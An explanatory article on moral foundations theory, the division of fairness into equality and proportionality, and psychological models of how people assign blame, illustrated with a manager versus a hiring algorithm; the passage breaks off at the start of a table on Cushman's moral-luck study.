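# Moral foundations theory, fairness, and why people blame humans more than machines

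## What are moral foundations, and what is blame?

Moral foundations theory is a theory in social psychology about where moral judgments come from. According to the theory, people in any culture can build their morality on a few basic concerns, called moral foundations, which include care for the vulnerable, fairness and loyalty. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham developed it from 2004 onwards to explain why moral codes around the world resemble each other yet differ so sharply. The fairness foundation is the concern with cheating, bias, reciprocity and just shares. When an act is unfair, people usually also ask whom to blame for it.

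A company might never select qualified applicants from one ethnic group, either because a hiring manager chooses whom to interview or because a hiring algorithm scores the applications and produces the same list. The rejected applicants have the same complaint in both cases, but observers may react differently to the manager and the algorithm. To find out whether they do, researchers need to specify which reaction they are measuring. Calling the practice wrong, blaming someone for it, holding someone responsible and being angry are separate reactions, though people often conflate them in everyday speech and in a good deal of research.

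### From one virtue to five foundations

Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology in the 1960s, claimed that all of morality is about justice. He thought children learn what is fair by taking other people's perspectives, and that respect for authority or loyalty to a group is a stage they ought to outgrow. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that an ethic of care develops alongside the ethic of justice and does not derive from it, and Kohlberg eventually conceded the point.

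Based on research in Bhubaneswar, India, the anthropologist Richard Shweder argued that people talk about morality in terms of three ethics: autonomy (harm, rights, justice), community (duty, respect, loyalty) and divinity (purity, sanctity, sin). The Brahmins he and his colleagues studied considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. That judgment is hard to explain with a psychology of justice and care, because nobody is hurt or cheated.

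Haidt had worked with Shweder and wanted to connect this anthropology with evolutionary biology. He and Joseph looked for concerns that appear in moral codes around the world and that biologists could already explain. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) compares the five concerns on the resulting list to the tongue's five kinds of taste receptor, which are the same for every cuisine.

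| Foundation | Violation | Problem facing our ancestors | Typical emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Harm | Protecting children | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator |
| Fairness | Cheating | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Anger, gratitude, guilt |
| Loyalty | Betrayal | Forming cohesive coalitions | Group pride, rage at traitors |
| Authority | Subversion | Getting on within hierarchies | Respect, fear |
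| Sanctity, or purity | Degradation | Avoiding communicable disease | Disgust |

The list was always open to revision. In 2007 the researchers offered a thousand dollars to anyone who could show that a foundation should be added or removed. Nobody won the full sum, but three entries earned half of it. Two proposed waste and ownership. The third, from John Jost, pointed to concerns about liberty and oppression, and liberty has been the leading candidate for a sixth foundation since. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, later split fairness into equality and proportionality.

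The list rests on four claims, and Graham and colleagues accept that the theory would have to be abandoned if any of them proved false. First, the moral mind has an innate first draft, meaning that it is organized in advance of experience but has plenty of room to change. Second, culture edits that draft. Third, moral judgments come mostly from quick intuitions, and people reason afterwards, largely to defend those judgments. Fourth, there are several foundations because our ancestors faced several kinds of social problem.

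The idea of a first draft explains how an old concern can extend to new objects. The original trigger of the fairness foundation is a partner who cheats. Today the triggers include strangers we hear about in gossip, and even a vending machine that takes a dollar and delivers no soda. The vending machine is relevant to the hiring case because, on this theory, an inanimate object can already make people feel cheated. But a customer who feels cheated and hits the machine doesn't necessarily blame it.

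### What makes a concern a foundation

Critics complained that the list was arbitrary, put together from a handful of books and articles. Graham and colleagues answered with five criteria and used fairness to illustrate each.

For a concern to count as a moral foundation, people must commonly use it to judge third parties, even when they have no stake in the matter. In the case of fairness, hunter-gatherers, merchants in Michigan and college roommates all gossip about people who cheat or take more than their share. The reaction must also be automatic and carry feeling. When children receive unequal portions, disappointment often shows within a second on the face of the child who got less. Finally, the concern must be culturally widespread, though it need not be universal, because a culture can suppress a foundation. Anthropologists have not yet found a society in which reciprocity is unimportant.

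The fourth criterion is evidence of innate preparedness, meaning signs of the concern in other primates or in children too young to have learned it. Infants, for example, notice when one person treats others unfairly. The fifth is an evolutionary model, worked out beforehand, that shows how the trait helped those who had it. For fairness, this is Robert Trivers's 1971 account of reciprocal altruism, in which animals gain by returning favors and refusing to help cheats. A candidate that meets all five criteria must also be distinct from the foundations already on the list.

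Graham and colleagues think fairness meets every criterion "extremely well". That seems generous for the fourth, innate preparedness. They acknowledge that the evidence from other primates is mostly anecdotal, and other researchers dispute the few laboratory results, so most of the support comes from the infant studies.

A more basic objection is that there is only one foundation. *The Moral Domain* (2025) argues that intuitive perceptions of harm, which vary with culture, drive all judgments of right and wrong. Kurt Gray and his colleagues had earlier proposed that every moral judgment fits one template, an agent who intends harm and a patient who suffers it. Graham and colleagues reply that the template fits every judgment only if "harm" is stretched to cover anything people dislike. They also cite findings that the template does not easily explain, such as harsh judgments of a person's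 character after acts that hurt nobody. In the hiring case, the rejected applicants lose income and perhaps self-respect, as well as a fair chance. Both camps can therefore explain why people object, so the case cannot settle the dispute.

### Individuals, groups and the limits of description

Researchers usually sort the five foundations into two categories. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which hold groups and institutions together. American liberals tend to score slightly higher than conservatives on the individualizing foundations, and conservatives score higher on the binding ones.

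The division is convenient but somewhat shaky. Kosic, Theodorou and Leone (2025), in *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?*, report that some studies support five separate factors and others support two. Neither version fitted the answers well in their own sample of 184 Italians. Some critics add that fairness is not strictly about individuals. In the hiring case, for example, each applicant suffers a personal injustice, but the pattern is visible only at the level of the ethnic group.

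Jost raised a different worry, arguing that calling loyalty, authority and sanctity "moral" could make blind obedience or racism seem respectable. Graham and colleagues granted that some of their earlier writing had not clearly separated description from prescription, and they restated the theory's purpose as "purely descriptive". If observers turn out to blame the manager more than the algorithm, the theory may help explain why, but whether they are right to do so is a question for ethics.

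### How researchers measure the foundations

The best-known measure of moral foundations is the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, which Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek released in 2008. In the first part, people rate from 0 to 5 how relevant different considerations are to deciding whether something is right or wrong. One of the fairness items is "Whether or not some people were treated differently than others". In the second part, they rate their agreement with statements such as "Justice is the most important requirement for a society." Each foundation's score is the total of six items and ranges from 0 to 30. The average politically moderate American scores 20.5 on fairness. Two further items catch careless respondents. For example, people who rate being good at math as highly relevant to right and wrong are probably not reading the questions.

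The questionnaire has known weaknesses. Atari and colleagues note that answers to items on the same foundation are often less consistent with each other than psychologists normally require, particularly outside Western samples, and that a test of the short form in 27 countries produced scores that researchers could not meaningfully compare. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) used data from 464,229 people and found that a statistical model fitted the answers much better once it allowed for the questionnaire's two kinds of item. Some apparent moral differences between people may therefore be differences in how they handle a type of question. Another limitation is that a person can rate fairness as extremely relevant and still be lenient when a colleague cheats.

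Researchers published the Moral Foundations Vignettes in 2015 to measure how people judge particular acts. Each of the 132 one-sentence scenarios begins "You see" and describes a breach of one foundation or, for comparison, a harmless oddity such as drinking a whole cup of coffee with a spoon. The fairness scenarios include a runner taking a shortcut in a marathon and an employee lying about her hours.

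In the first study, about thirty people rated how morally wrong the behavior in each scenario was, from 0 to 4, and then picked the main reason from a list with one option per foundation. A scenario stayed in the set only if at least 60% of them chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20% chose any other single foundation. Average wrongness ratings for the foundations ranged from 2.0 for loyalty to 2.8 for sanctity, compared with 0.2 for the oddities. In a second study, with 510 people, the researchers checked whether scenarios from the same foundation received similar ratings. Most did, but a few fairness scenarios overlapped with authority, typically those in which a child or student deceives an adult in charge. Ninety scenarios passed both rounds.

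Two features of this set matter for the hiring case. First, the researchers deliberately left race, gender and structural inequality out of the fairness scenarios to avoid measuring political attitudes instead of moral concerns. One scenario features a woman who gets a job only because her father is friends with the boss, but none involves a company that shuts out an ethnic group. Second, participants in the original studies rated how wrong the acts were and did not have to say how much blame someone like the cheating runner deserved.

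### Wrongness, blame and their neighbors

That last gap is easy to overlook because psychologists have used "moral judgment" to mean several different things. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, collected measures from the literature and found that researchers had used the term for questions about whether an act was bad, forbidden, inappropriate or wrong, and about how much blame the person deserved. He sorts these measures into evaluations (this is bad), norm judgments (this is forbidden), wrongness judgments and blame judgments. A finding about one kind of judgment may not hold for another.

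Wrongness is a judgment of the act. Someone can say it is wrong to turn down every applicant from one ethnic group without saying who did it. Malle describes an experiment in which people judged the theft of clothes worth $1,000 by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. How bad they found the theft depended on how close they were to the thief, but how morally wrong they found it did not. One experiment about theft is thin support for a general rule, but it suggests that people could find a decision about equally wrong whether the manager or the algorithm made it.

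Malle argues that people reserve "morally wrong" for intentional violations. In a random sample of a hundred uses of the phrase in American English, only one arguably referred to something unintended. *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar* defines wrongdoing more narrowly, as a breach of a norm, and holds that the intention behind it often does not matter. If wrongness requires intention, people who call the algorithm's selections morally wrong are either crediting it with something like intentions or thinking of the humans behind it. If a breached norm is enough, their answer can be explained without assuming either.

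Blame is an observer's judgment of how much to hold a wrong against the actor. Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues (2024), in *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, imagine a neighbor who cheats on his taxes to pay for his daughter's education. Someone may think the cheating is wrong and still blame him only a little. The same can happen in the hiring case if the manager was applying a rule from head office and didn't know how it affected one group of applicants.

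The evidence is less clear on how far judgments of wrongness and blame draw on different information. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Mental states* and conclude that wrongness depends mainly on what the actor intended and believed, while blame and punishment also depend heavily on the outcome. Gaboriaud and colleagues tested a similar claim on 145 French psychology students, who rated scenarios that varied the actor's intent, the outcome and whether the actor had caused it. All three affected the ratings, but the weight of intent and outcome did not clearly differ between wrongness and blame. It therefore seems safer to distinguish the two by what is judged, the act for wrongness and the actor for blame, than by the information they draw on.

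Responsibility is the most ambiguous of these words. Malle lists several meanings, all of which appear in the hiring case. The algorithm is responsible for the list in the sense that it caused it. The manager is responsible for fair hiring in the sense that it is part of the job. An adult of sound mind is responsible in the sense of being able to make moral decisions, which few would say of a scoring program. And people who ask "who is responsible for this?" often just mean "who is to blame?" Moral psychologists have largely stopped using the term because of this ambiguity. When people in a survey call an algorithm "responsible", they may mean only that it produced the output.

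Moral outrage is anger at a wrong, usually with a wish to see the wrongdoer punished. *Modern Moral Psychology* (Malle and Robbins, 2025) treats moral judgments, moral emotions and moral sanctions as separate topics. Judgment and emotion don't always occur together. A labor lawyer who has seen a hundred such managers may blame this one fully and feel very little, while a rejected applicant may be furious without having decided whom to blame.

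Punishment is something people do to a wrongdoer or think should happen to one. Gaboriaud and colleagues consider it closer to a moral action than to a judgment. There is some evidence that children's decisions about punishment develop separately from their moral judgments. Kupfer and colleagues report that by the age of four or five, children are less inclined to call an accidental harm naughty, but they keep assigning punishment by the damage done until about seven. The company can punish its manager by dismissing them, but withdrawing the algorithm looks more like a repair than a penalty.

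That appearance has to do with mind perception, which is how much of a mind an observer sees in something. Psychologists divide it into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. Most adults appear to have plenty of both. A newborn baby seems to feel a great deal but plan very little, while a hiring algorithm might seem able to choose among applicants but unable to feel anything. These impressions can be wrong, but they still matter for moral judgment. An observer who sees no agency in the algorithm has little reason to think it meant to exclude anyone, and one who sees no experience in it will not expect a penalty to hurt it.

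## Is fairness one moral concern or several?

Moral foundations theory began with a single fairness foundation, but two people who care about fairness can disagree about what is fair. Suppose two salespeople share a $12,000 bonus pool, and Ana brought in two thirds of the sales and Ben one third. An equal split gives each of them $6,000, while a split by output gives Ana $8,000 and Ben $4,000. Ana can call the equal split unfair because it gives Ben $2,000 that she earned, and Ben can call the split by output unfair because it leaves him with half as much as a colleague on the same team.

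Ben is appealing to equality and Ana to proportionality. When n people share a pool P and person i contributes xᵢ, equality gives each person P/n, while proportionality gives person i P · xᵢ / (x₁ + … + xₙ). The two rules agree only when everyone has contributed the same amount. Whether they agree therefore depends on what counts as a contribution. If Ana and Ben worked equally hard but Ana had the richer sales territory, a split in proportion to effort is the same as an equal split.

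### From reciprocity to proportionality

The original fairness foundation was mostly about reciprocity and cheating, and its evolutionary basis was Trivers's account of reciprocal altruism. Suppose a favor takes one unit from the giver and gives three to the receiver. Two animals that take turns helping each other each gain two units from every pair of favors. An animal that accepts a favor and gives nothing back gains three, but it loses all the later exchanges if its partner then refuses to help. Cheating is therefore better than reciprocating only if the partner fails to notice or the two are unlikely to meet again. Trivers argued that emotions such as anger at cheats and guilt about cheating evolved to keep these exchanges going.

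This model does not imply that everyone should have the same amount, or that the best worker should have the most, but moral foundations theory included both ideas under fairness. For example, the first *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* includes a statement that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing, which has little to do with returning favors.

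In his 2012 book *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt narrowed the fairness foundation to proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve and that cheats and free riders should not prosper. He also added a liberty foundation, which covers resentment of people who dominate others, and argued that much of the demand for equality came from this new foundation. On this view, Ana's complaint is about fairness, but Ben's is not.

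Atari and colleagues describe two criticisms of how moral foundations theory treated fairness. Janoff-Bulman and Carnes objected in 2013 that the theory neglected equality and ignored systemic inequality, and other researchers argued in 2019 and 2020 that proportionality was distinct from the existing fairness foundation and should be added separately. Atari and colleagues accepted both criticisms and replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality.

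Atari and colleagues took their definitions of equality and proportionality from the psychologist Tage Rai and the anthropologist Alan Fiske. Equality covers equal treatment, equal say, equal chances and identical shares, as well as returning like for like. Proportionality covers rewards and punishments that match a person's costs, contribution, effort, merit or guilt. Psychologists used to call this equity, but Atari and colleagues avoid the word because in public debate it has come to mean equal outcomes across groups.

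### Testing the split in 25 populations

Atari and colleagues ran three studies. The first, with 3,360 people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, started with 116 statements, including 18 about equality and 25 about proportionality. Over three rounds, they cut the pool to 50, mainly by dropping statements that did not fit well with others on the same foundation or repeated them. The second study, with 3,902 people in 19 other populations, produced the final *Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2*, which has six statements for each of six foundations. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. In the third study, 1,410 people, mostly Americans, completed the old and new questionnaires along with measures of related attitudes.

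The researchers used factor analysis to test whether equality and proportionality were separate concerns. This method groups statements by how closely people's answers rise and fall together. The equality statements included "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income", and the proportionality statements included "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money". People who agreed with one would tend to reject the other if the two were opposite ends of a single scale, but would tend to accept or reject both if they expressed a single concern with fairness.

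Neither happened to a great extent. Across the 19 populations, the correlation between equality and proportionality scores averaged 0.21, on a scale from -1 to 1. It ranged from -0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. In Belgium, then, whether someone wants Ana to earn more than Ben barely predicts whether they think the rich have too much. The correlation in the third study was 0.02.

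The split is less clear for individual statements. Factor analysis gives each statement a loading, which measures how strongly it belongs with a factor, and researchers usually look for at least 0.30. "I feel good when I see cheaters get caught and punished" loaded at only 0.29 on proportionality. Catching cheats was central to the original fairness foundation, but it does not fit very securely anywhere in the revised theory. A statement about recognition for merit loaded at 0.27 on proportionality and 0.40 on authority.

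All six equality statements are about money, rewards or resources, and none is about equal treatment by an official or an employer. The scale therefore measures support for equal shares, which is only part of equality as Atari and colleagues define it.

### Politics and culture

People who scored higher on equality tended to be more left-wing, while those who scored higher on proportionality tended to be more right-wing. On a ten-point scale from left to right, with the other foundations held constant, a one-point rise in equality was associated with a position 0.57 points further left, and a one-point rise in proportionality with a position 0.30 points further right. People at both political extremes scored somewhat higher on equality and somewhat lower on proportionality than a straight line would predict.

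In the UK World Values Survey's *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, Atari and Haidt also describe proportionality as a bridge between left and right, writing that people on both sides value merit and effort. Conservatives can score higher on a principle that most liberals also accept, so the two descriptions are compatible. Proportionality had a higher average score than equality in all 19 populations, but the wording of the questions probably accounts for part of that gap. It is easier to agree that a raise should reflect effort than that everyone should have the same income.

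Later work in Poland found a similar political pattern. *Proportionality as a predictor of utilitarian sacrifices*, which reports three studies with 765 people, links equality to support for the welfare state and proportionality to socially conservative attitudes. In *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) predict much the same for Germany, where disputes over welfare reform and inheritance law set equal outcomes against rewards for contribution. They have published their plan and hypotheses but no results yet.

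The cultural findings are weaker. People in countries culturally more distant from the United States scored slightly higher on proportionality, with a correlation of 0.18. The correlation for equality was 0.16, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Atari and colleagues also suggest that equality is more central to the moral outlook of Western societies and proportionality more central elsewhere. That claim is based on 14 countries, and neither correlation behind it was statistically significant, so it is best treated as a hypothesis.

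### How the new questionnaire compares with the old

The new scales have higher internal consistency than the fairness scale they replaced. In the third study, the old scale scored 0.67, just below the usual minimum of 0.70, while equality scored 0.87 and proportionality 0.78. However, *The immorality of too much money* (2025) reports 0.88 for equality in Belgium but 0.68 for proportionality, which is also below the minimum.

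The new questionnaire also predicted other attitudes and traits better. Across 30 measures, including empathy, religiosity and support for redistribution, it explained an average of 37% of the variation between people, compared with 30% for the old one. It still explained significantly more when the researchers left proportionality out, so the extra scale was not the only reason for the improvement.

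In the same comparison, the old fairness scores correlated more strongly with the new measure of care (0.45) than with equality (0.33) or proportionality (0.20). Some earlier findings about people who value fairness may therefore be about compassionate people instead.

In the new scores, equality correlated at 0.56 with support for redistribution, as expected. But it also correlated at 0.42 with a preference for distributing rewards by merit, almost as strongly as proportionality did, at 0.50. That is odd, because the equality scale includes a statement favoring equal rewards even when some people worked harder. One possible explanation is that some participants tend to agree with whatever they read. The questionnaire has no built-in way to detect this habit, because agreeing raises the score on every statement.

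### Can researchers compare scores between countries?

A difference in average scores between two countries is meaningful only if the questionnaire works the same way in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance and usually test for it in steps. Configural invariance means that the same statements group together in each country. Metric invariance means that a given increase in concern for a foundation also changes people's answers to each of its statements by the same amount in each country. Scalar invariance means, in addition, that people with the same level of concern give the same answers on average, whichever country they live in. Without scalar invariance, comparing countries' averages is like comparing weights from two bathroom scales when one reads two kilos too high.

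For example, in a country where parents feel obliged to pass on the family farm, people may reject the statement about inheritance even though they care about fairness as much as anyone else. A researcher who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that they care less.

Researchers tested the 20-item short form of the old questionnaire in 27 countries, which they divided into three sets of nine. At the configural step, they fitted the five-foundation model to each country in the first set. In all nine, the model produced impossible estimates, with correlations between foundations greater than 1. This usually means that people's answers reflect fewer distinct concerns than the model assumes.

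The researchers built a looser model from the combined answers of those nine countries. Only half of the statements belonged mainly with the foundation they were supposed to measure. The new model ran in six countries of the second set, but a standard index of fit, on which 0.95 is good, fell from 0.87 to 0.62 when the researchers imposed scalar invariance. In the third set, the model ran in only two countries. Without a common structure, scores from different countries could not be compared on the same scale.

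This failure does not necessarily mean that the foundations are a Western invention. The short form has only four statements per foundation, and most of the national samples contained a few hundred people. Everyone also saw the statements in the same order, which may have made answers to neighboring statements more alike.

Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019). They tested the short form in 30 societies and found the same five factors in WEIRD cultures (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and in others. But the statements' factor loadings differed between the two groups, which suggests configural invariance without full metric invariance. The two studies disagree about whether people everywhere distinguish the same five concerns, and neither provides good grounds for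 ranking countries by fairness scores.

Atari and colleagues tested the new questionnaire with a more forgiving method called alignment, which allows a few large differences between countries in how statements work, as long as most differences are negligible. By convention, up to 25% of the estimates may differ. Among the estimates that matter most for comparing averages, 11% differed for proportionality and 22% for equality, while purity failed at 40%. Cautious comparisons of the two fairness scores therefore seem reasonable. But because the tests were different, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement over the old questionnaire is due to better statements.

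Other researchers have mostly supported the revision. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of questionnaires used around the world, found limited evidence for the old structure outside the West and better results for the new one. *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2* (Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández, 2026) reports adequate reliability in four studies, the largest with 956 people. These results show that equality and proportionality can be measured separately, but they don't establish that the two are separate foundations in the evolutionary sense. Rival theories explain the same disagreements about fairness in other ways.

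### Unfairness as harm

Gray proposes that every moral judgment fits a template of harm, a view known as dyadic morality. It implies that people condemn unfair acts because they see them as harmful. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, reject the view that people condemn an act first and then look for a victim to justify themselves. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, add that people everywhere perceive harm through the same elements, including intention, causation and suffering, even when they disagree about what is harmful. In the bonus pool case, a supporter of equal shares would see Ben as the victim of the split by output, and a supporter of proportionality would see Ana as the victim of the equal split.

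Atari and colleagues reply that theories of this kind offer no reason, apart from simplicity, why humans should have only one morality. They add that the connections between foundations vary across cultures, which a theory with several foundations can easily accommodate. But dyadic morality can also accommodate their main result on fairness. If some people notice victims like Ben more readily and others notice victims like Ana, a person's equality and proportionality scores can differ even if all their judgments are based on perceived harm.

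The bonus pool could be used for a better test. Each split leaves one person $2,000 short of what the other rule would give them. Researchers could ask people how much harm each split does and how wrong it is. If people saw equal harm in both splits but still condemned only the one that broke their preferred rule, harm could not fully explain their judgments.

### Fairness as cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues argue that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. Their theory, morality as cooperation, has seven elements: family, group, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property. Returning favors comes under reciprocity, dividing a disputed resource under fairness, and theft under property. Ana and Ben are therefore arguing about fairness, but if Ben had covered for Ana and she later refused to cover for him, his complaint would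 be about reciprocity.

Atari and colleagues object that this list leaves out purity, which is important in many non-Western societies. That is a reasonable criticism of the theory as a whole, but it has little bearing on how to divide up fairness.

Researchers in Türkiye gave 1,099 people both the new moral foundations questionnaire and one based on Curry's theory, and the answers fitted each theory's proposed structure well. The moral foundations scores explained more of the variation in measures such as religiosity and political ideology, an average of 12% compared with 5% for Curry's. Curry's questionnaire better predicted how much money people gave to a stranger or put into a common pool, but its highest correlation was only about 0.22, compared with 0.09 for the moral foundations scores. Agreement with a statement about fairness is evidently a poor guide to how someone will share money.

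Theorists disagree about where reciprocity belongs. Rai and Fiske place returning like for like under equality, Haidt (2012) places punishing cheats under proportionality, and Curry treats reciprocity as a separate element.

### Fairness as a feature of relationships

Rai and Fiske's own theory builds on Fiske's relational models, four basic ways people organize their dealings with each other. People may pool what they have, defer to rank, keep things even or exchange in proportion. Moral rules regulate these relationships, so what counts as fair depends on which kind of relationship people think they are in. Two friends may split a restaurant bill equally on Friday and expect to be paid by output at work on Monday. Ana and Ben may disagree because Ben sees the sales team as a partnership of equals and Ana sees it as a market.

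Atari and colleagues borrowed the definitions of equality and proportionality from this theory but used them to measure differences between individuals. Each respondent gets one score for equality and one for proportionality, whatever the setting. These scores are useful for comparing people, but they can hide that the same person applies different rules at home and at work. The relationship described in a scenario may matter as much as a person's scores for predicting how they will judge a particular act.

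### What kind of unfairness do blame experiments use?

Experiments on blame, including those that compare humans with machines, use several kinds of unfair act, such as bribery, biased refereeing, group discrimination and selfish splits. These acts do not all break the same principle in the same way.

| Violation | How it breaks equality | How it breaks proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| An official takes a bribe for a permit | People with the same claim get different treatment | Payment decides the outcome instead of merit |
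| A referee favors one team | The same foul brings different penalties | Penalties do not match guilt, and the better team may lose |
| An employer rejects everyone from one ethnic group | Applicants do not have an equal chance | Better-qualified applicants may lose to worse ones |
| One person keeps most of a shared sum | The shares are unequal | It does so only if the person did not earn the larger share |

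Bribery, biased refereeing and discrimination usually violate both principles, so Ana and Ben could disagree about the bonus pool and still agree that a referee who favors one team is unfair. But discrimination can violate equality alone. If an employer uses ethnicity only to choose between equally qualified candidates, nobody loses to a less qualified one, but the candidates do not have an equal chance.

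Which fairness rule an act breaks depends most on the details when the act is a selfish split. If an experimenter hands two people $10 that neither has earned and one of them keeps $9, the split breaks both equality and proportionality, because proportionality also calls for equal shares when contributions are equal. If the person who keeps $9 did nine tenths of the work, the split breaks only equality. Participants who don't know who earned the money have to guess, and their ratings will partly reflect those guesses.

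The equality scale in the new questionnaire fits selfish splits much better than the other three violations. Someone who sees nothing wrong with unequal incomes may still be furious at an employer who excludes an ethnic group. The old questionnaire's item on differential treatment is more relevant to discrimination, but it is only one of six items in the fairness score. Researchers would need a separate measure of support for equal treatment to find out whether a concern for equality affects reactions to discrimination.

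## How does an unfair act lead to blame?

Moral foundations theory can explain why people condemn an act, such as a company shutting out an ethnic group, but not how they decide whom to blame, or how much. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) treat the foundations as one possible description of the norms people apply, and argue that blame begins when a norm is breached. They add that Haidt's work on moral intuition concerns whether something is bad or wrong, and that people need more information before they blame anyone for it.

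People can say that an act is wrong without being able to say why. Blaming the manager without giving a reason is much less acceptable, because blame can make someone lose their reputation or job. Others expect the critic to point to facts, such as that the manager meant to exclude the group or could have prevented it. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the same theory, describes how communities set these standards of evidence.

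### The path model of blame

In Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe's path model of blame, an observer notices that an event broke a norm and asks whether a person or group caused it. If someone did, the observer asks whether they acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, the observer considers the agent's reasons, which can justify the act or make it worse. If it was unintentional, the observer considers whether the agent had a duty to prevent the outcome and was able to do so, which includes being able to foresee it.

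The hiring manager could end up at any point on this path, depending on the facts:

| Why the company selected nobody from the group | What the observer concludes | Expected blame |
|---|---|---|
| A flood cut off the mail from the district where most of the group lives | No agent caused it | None, though people may be upset |
| The manager dislikes the group | Intentional, for a bad reason | The most |
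| The job is in a country that imprisons members of the group, and the manager wants to keep them safe | Intentional, for a reason that may justify it | Little, if the observer accepts the reason |
| The manager was standing in for a day and passed on a list that someone else had to check | Unintentional, with no duty to prevent it | Little or none |
| Head office set the criteria and kept the figures on ethnicity to itself | Unintentional, with a duty but no way of knowing | Little or none |
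| The manager had the figures and never looked at them | Unintentional, with a duty and the ability to prevent it | Considerable |

Whether an unfair act seems intentional depends largely on which event the observer is judging. According to Malle and his coauthors, adults consider an act fully intentional if the agent wanted the result, believed the act would bring it about, intended to act, had the skill to do so and was aware of acting. A manager may meet all these conditions for each rejection without intending to exclude the group.

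Unconscious bias is a harder case. Suppose the manager sincerely tries to judge on merit but, without noticing, marks down applications with names typical of the group. Stafford (2015), in *Persuasive blame and third party blame*, asks how the path model accounts for such biases, since it directs blame at agents and not at processes inside them. One possible answer is the unintentional branch, where observers can ask whether the manager should have known about the risk and could have reduced it, for example by having someone remove the names. There is little direct evidence on how people judge such duties, because most experiments use cases where the duty is obvious. But Hamilton reported in 1986 that people expect more of those higher up in a hierarchy and blame them more when things go wrong.

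People can blame someone for an unfair act quickly and without conscious reasoning. *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022) includes a scenario in which a referee intentionally makes bad calls that help a favored team. Readers learn from one sentence who acted, that the act was deliberate and what the motive was, so they have little left to work out.

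### Do people ask the questions in this order?

Malle's team tested the order by having participants read about events that broke a norm and ask whatever they liked before deciding who or what was to blame. When participants knew only that something bad had happened, they mostly asked about its cause. Once they knew that a person had caused it, they asked whether it was intentional. If they learned that it was, they asked about the person's reasons. When the event was unintentional, they often asked about prevention, but also about background details and other people's involvement.

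In another version, the researchers offered participants specific information. Participants accepted the type that came next on the path most often and most quickly, even when they had only two seconds to decide.

The team also studied how people revise their judgments of blame. Participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident, and rated how much blame he deserved. They then learned either whether he could have prevented it or why he had done it on purpose. They took longer to revise their ratings when the new information moved the act from the unintentional branch to the intentional one. They were still slower when most of the scenarios involved such a switch, so surprise alone does not explain the delay.

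These findings support the proposed order, but they come from the researchers who devised the model. They also show more about which questions people ask than about how impartially people answer them. Spellman argues in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that blame may be a back-and-forth process that depends on imagining how things could have gone differently. For example, someone who already blames the manager may dwell on how easily the manager could have interviewed one more applicant, and then see the manager's choices as a more important cause.

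### When the wish to blame comes first

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, distinguish "blame-late" models, in which people work out what was in the agent's mind before they blame, from "blame-early" models, in which they blame first. The most developed blame-early model is Alicke's (2000) culpable control model, from *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*. Alicke agrees that people consider causation, intention and foresight, which he treats as aspects of personal control. But he argues that quick emotional reactions to the event and the people involved push observers towards blame, and that observers then interpret the evidence to support it.

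Someone who dislikes the manager may demand less proof of bias than they would if the manager were a friend. They may also look mainly for facts that support the charge, or read more into the same evidence, as when an observer assumes that a sexist employer acted to upset the women on the staff. In *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018) go further and describe blame as automatic, with people revising their criteria to fit an initial suspicion.

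In an experiment in *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), participants read about a driver who had an accident while speeding home to hide something from his parents. The story also mentioned hazards such as a slippery road. Participants were more likely to name the driver as the main cause if he was hiding cocaine than if he was hiding an anniversary present.

A later experiment by Mazzocco and Alicke examined how people search for evidence. Participants read about a subway passenger who felt threatened by four teenagers asking for money and shot one of them dead. Some participants learned that the teenagers were gang members, others that they were star athletes collecting for their football team. Participants could then choose three of four witnesses' testimonies to read. Two witnesses favored the prosecution and two the defense. Of the participants who thought the teenagers were athletes,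 75% chose more prosecution than defense testimony, compared with 40% of those who thought they were gang members.

Alicke expects these biases to be strongest when the evidence is weak or ambiguous, and to matter less when the facts are clear, for example when someone causes harm during an epileptic seizure.

### Blame and bad luck

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two drunk drivers who behave equally badly and lose control on an icy road. One hits a tree, and the other, through worse luck, hits a girl. In Massachusetts, the first driver can expect a $250 fine, while the second faces at least two and a half years in prison.

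Cushman tested which judgments depend on luck by independently varying whether the agent believed an act would cause harm, whether the agent wanted it to, and whether the harm occurred. In one scenario, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She may or may not expect the heat to burn her partner's hand, she may or may not want it to, and the partner either gets burned or lets go in time. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong the behavior was, how much blame the agent deserved, or how severe the punishment should be. The table shows what share of the variation in average ratings each factor explained.

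| Judgment | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
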